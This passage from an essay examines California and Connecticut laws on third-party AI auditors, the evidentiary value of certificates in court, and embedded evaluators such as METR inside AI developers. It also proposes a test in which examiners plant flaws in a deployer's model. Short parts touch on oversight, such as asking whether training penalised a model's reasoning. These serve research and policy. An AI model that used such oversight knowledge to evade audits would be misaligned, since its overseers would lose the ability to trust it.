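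The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier, and no company has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause covers harm from using a model as well as from developing it, so deployers could rely on it too. But it refers only to whether an audit was performed, not to the result, and a claimant might cite the same audit to show that the company knew about a flaw.

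The audits also became narrower, shifting from certifying the AI system towards certifying the company's processes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version of the bill under which auditors would have checked whether an AI system complied with state law, or assessed it against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final law, a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply. Verifiers must still show that they can assess the risks of a system in operation, so nothing prevents them from offering more than the covered audit.

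A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The alliance welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission and state safety standards, but still thought it too early for one state to create its own framework. A company that operates in many states could have to pay for several similar audits. The law partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable.

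Connecticut has stayed closer to Fathom's model. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme under which the state may approve up to five verifiers from October 2027. Each applicant must define an acceptable level for every risk it covers, choose metrics and targets, and explain how it will keep checking that verified models meet those targets. A certificate would therefore cover a model's results as well as its paperwork.

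The legal benefit, which Fathom calls "evidentiary support", is modest, and its conditions are sensible. A company can show its certificate to a court only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within what the verifier checked. It cannot use the certificate against the state, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. The certificate would not help the lender, since a wrongly refused borrower has usually lost only money.

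CBIA, the state's main business lobby, complains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot creates uncertainty for developers. The timetable is also a problem, because the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. Hardly any lawsuits over verified models will have reached a verdict by then, so the evaluation will reveal little about how courts treat the certificates.

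Other states are at earlier stages. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of whether to adopt a similar framework, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would create a licence for verifiers. Illinois went further for the largest developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed there in July requires them to undergo annual independent audits.

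### What a certificate is worth in court

California's "relevant but not conclusive" wording is close to what judges would have applied anyway. Under section 16 of the Restatement's third edition, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find negligence if a reasonable person would have done more. Private standards generally count as evidence of custom, which a court can find inadequate, as Hand did in the case of the tugs without radios.

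In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980), a four-year-old girl's cotton pyjamas caught fire when she reached across a stove. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against the manufacturer because there was evidence that it had known how dangerous the fabric was.

A presumption of care is less of an advance on ordinary evidence of care than it sounds, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Proof that a cheap test would have exposed the flaw would probably rebut the presumption too. The presumption matters most when the claimant has little evidence except the accident, because it would make it harder for a jury to infer carelessness from a malfunction. People harmed by opaque models are often in that position. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and the European Union's presumptions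 would help them, whereas a presumption of care for certified firms would make their cases harder to win.

It could also discourage the checks that due care requires. In the earlier invented example, a hidden flaw had an expected cost of $500,000 a year, and a $100,000 validation reduced that to $200,000. Suppose victims can recover half their losses, but only a tenth if the deployer holds a certificate that costs $50,000 a year and attests only to the deployer's process.

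| What the deployer buys | Cost of checks | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Validation | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Certificate | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $150,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |

A deployer that cared only about its own costs would buy the certificate and skip the validation it would have done if no certificate were available. If the certifier required validation first, the deployer could choose only among the other three rows, and buying both would be cheapest. A legislature that wants to reward certified firms should therefore closely examine what the certificate requires. California's weaker rule at least lets a court ask what the auditor tested.

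### Assessors inside the developers

Some auditors now work inside the companies that build the largest models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station in large banks. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Its other evaluators, among them SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

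Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. In the first results, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's interpretation of it.

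METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider without access to private data could hardly have made that judgement.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed subject and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

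Funding is a sensitive issue for such assessors even when they receive no fee. A METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators did much of the work with a model from the same family as the one they were investigating. METR also has its own funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller assessor might find it harder to criticise the company that supplied its computing power.

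Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, developers pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

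These assessors judge the developer's own risks, using whatever mixture of documents, tests and interviews they think best. A bank learns little about its loan agent from a report on how fast AI research is accelerating. But with their access, the assessors could answer questions that a bank cannot, such as whether the developer ever penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. The developer could let them publish the answer without revealing the details of how it trained the model.

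### A test of understanding

No legislature or standards body has adopted a test of whether a deployer understands its model. The possible test described below is an inference from the blind audits and prediction experiments, and none of the researchers proposed it.

An outside examiner would copy the deployer's model several times and plant a flaw in some of the copies. If the deployer can reach the model only through a vendor's interface, the examiner could instead pass the model's answers through a small program that alters some of them, for example by raising the predicted risk of everyone who had recently changed jobs. The deployer's team would then have a fixed time to say which copies were flawed and how, using its usual tools. False alarms would count against the team, since it could otherwise pass by listing every problem it could think of. The team should be allowed to use AI auditors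 if it also uses them in its daily work.

The team would also forecast the model's decisions on cases it had not seen. A raw score would be misleading, because if a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants, someone who predicts approval every time will be right 80 per cent of the time. The examiner should therefore include many borderline applicants and compare the team's forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the model will treat each applicant like the most similar one in the records. The examiner should also ask which change to an application would reverse the decision. A team that answers those questions correctly can probably also give refused applicants accurate reasons.

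The consequences of an error could set the pass mark, much as aviation's assurance levels tie evidence to the worst outcome. Let P be the chance that the model has a hidden flaw, L the yearly harm such a flaw would do, and q the share of flaws the team can find and correct. The expected harm that remains is P × L × (1 − q). If a regulator will tolerate no more than T, the team needs

q ≥ 1 − T / (P × L).

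Suppose the regulator in the invented example sets T at $200,000. The table also gives the number of flaws the examiner would need to plant to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the team meets the mark.

| Cost of each error | Expected harm before checks | Pass mark | Planted flaws needed if the team finds all | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500,000 | 60% | 6 | 10 |
| $20,000 | $2 million | 90% | 29 | 46 |
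| $100,000 | $10 million | 98% | 149 | 236 |

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaws in 23 of the 24 altered medical models in Liu and Yang's study. That result would meet the lowest mark for flaws of that kind, but not the 90 per cent mark. The small auditor in *AuditBench*, which succeeded 58 per cent of the time with its best tool, would probably fail even the lowest. An examiner is also unlikely to devise 149 different, realistic flaws for one model. So at the highest stakes, a deployer would usually have to reduce the harm an error can do, perhaps by capping automatic decisions, until a mark that someone could test was sufficient.

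Passing would not prove that the model's decisions are good. The pneumonia researchers could have predicted exactly how a model would treat patients with asthma, and the model would still have been dangerous. A deployer would also need results from real use and someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad rule.

### Objections and replies

Teams would soon learn to look for the flaws examiners usually plant. A lender's staff might become very good at finding bias against job-changers but never notice a fault in how the model reads foreign payslips. The blind audits support this worry, because success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaws. Examiners could keep the planted flaws secret, replace them often and copy some from real incidents at other firms. They could also include a few kinds of failure that no earlier test had covered and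 report the score on those separately. Even with these changes, the test would measure skill at finding planted flaws rather than natural ones.

A deployer that expected to fail the test with an opaque model might prepare by choosing a simpler one, which would be welcome.

What a bank's staff knew about the version of a model they were tested on also might not apply to the next version. Connecticut requires verifiers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its setting or its intended use. That works well for a credit model that the lender controls, but badly for a language model that a vendor updates without notice. A certificate could name the exact version and lapse when the vendor retires it, which would give banks a reason to demand fixed versions in their contracts. After a small update, the examiner could repeat only the forecasting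 questions, and run the full test again if the team's score fell.

A harder problem is that the company being examined usually pays the examiner. California lets a verifier charge the company market rates if the fee does not depend on the result. But even with fees fixed in advance, a verifier that gives too many failing results may lose customers to a more lenient one.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then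 polluted less. A deployer's understanding of its model is harder to recheck than pollution, but a state could still assign examiners in the same way and have a second examiner repeat a sample of the tests.

Finally, people may trust a certificate for things it does not cover. Customers who see a seal on a bank's website will not ask whether it concerns paperwork or accuracy. The bank's own staff may also check the model less than before. California's agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read that statement.

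A narrow certificate would be harder to misread. The lender's certificate might record that on 3 March four named employees found nine of ten flaws planted in version 2.1 of its credit model, as used for mortgages under $500,000. A court could see that this certificate had no bearing on a refused business loan or on a model those employees had never examined.
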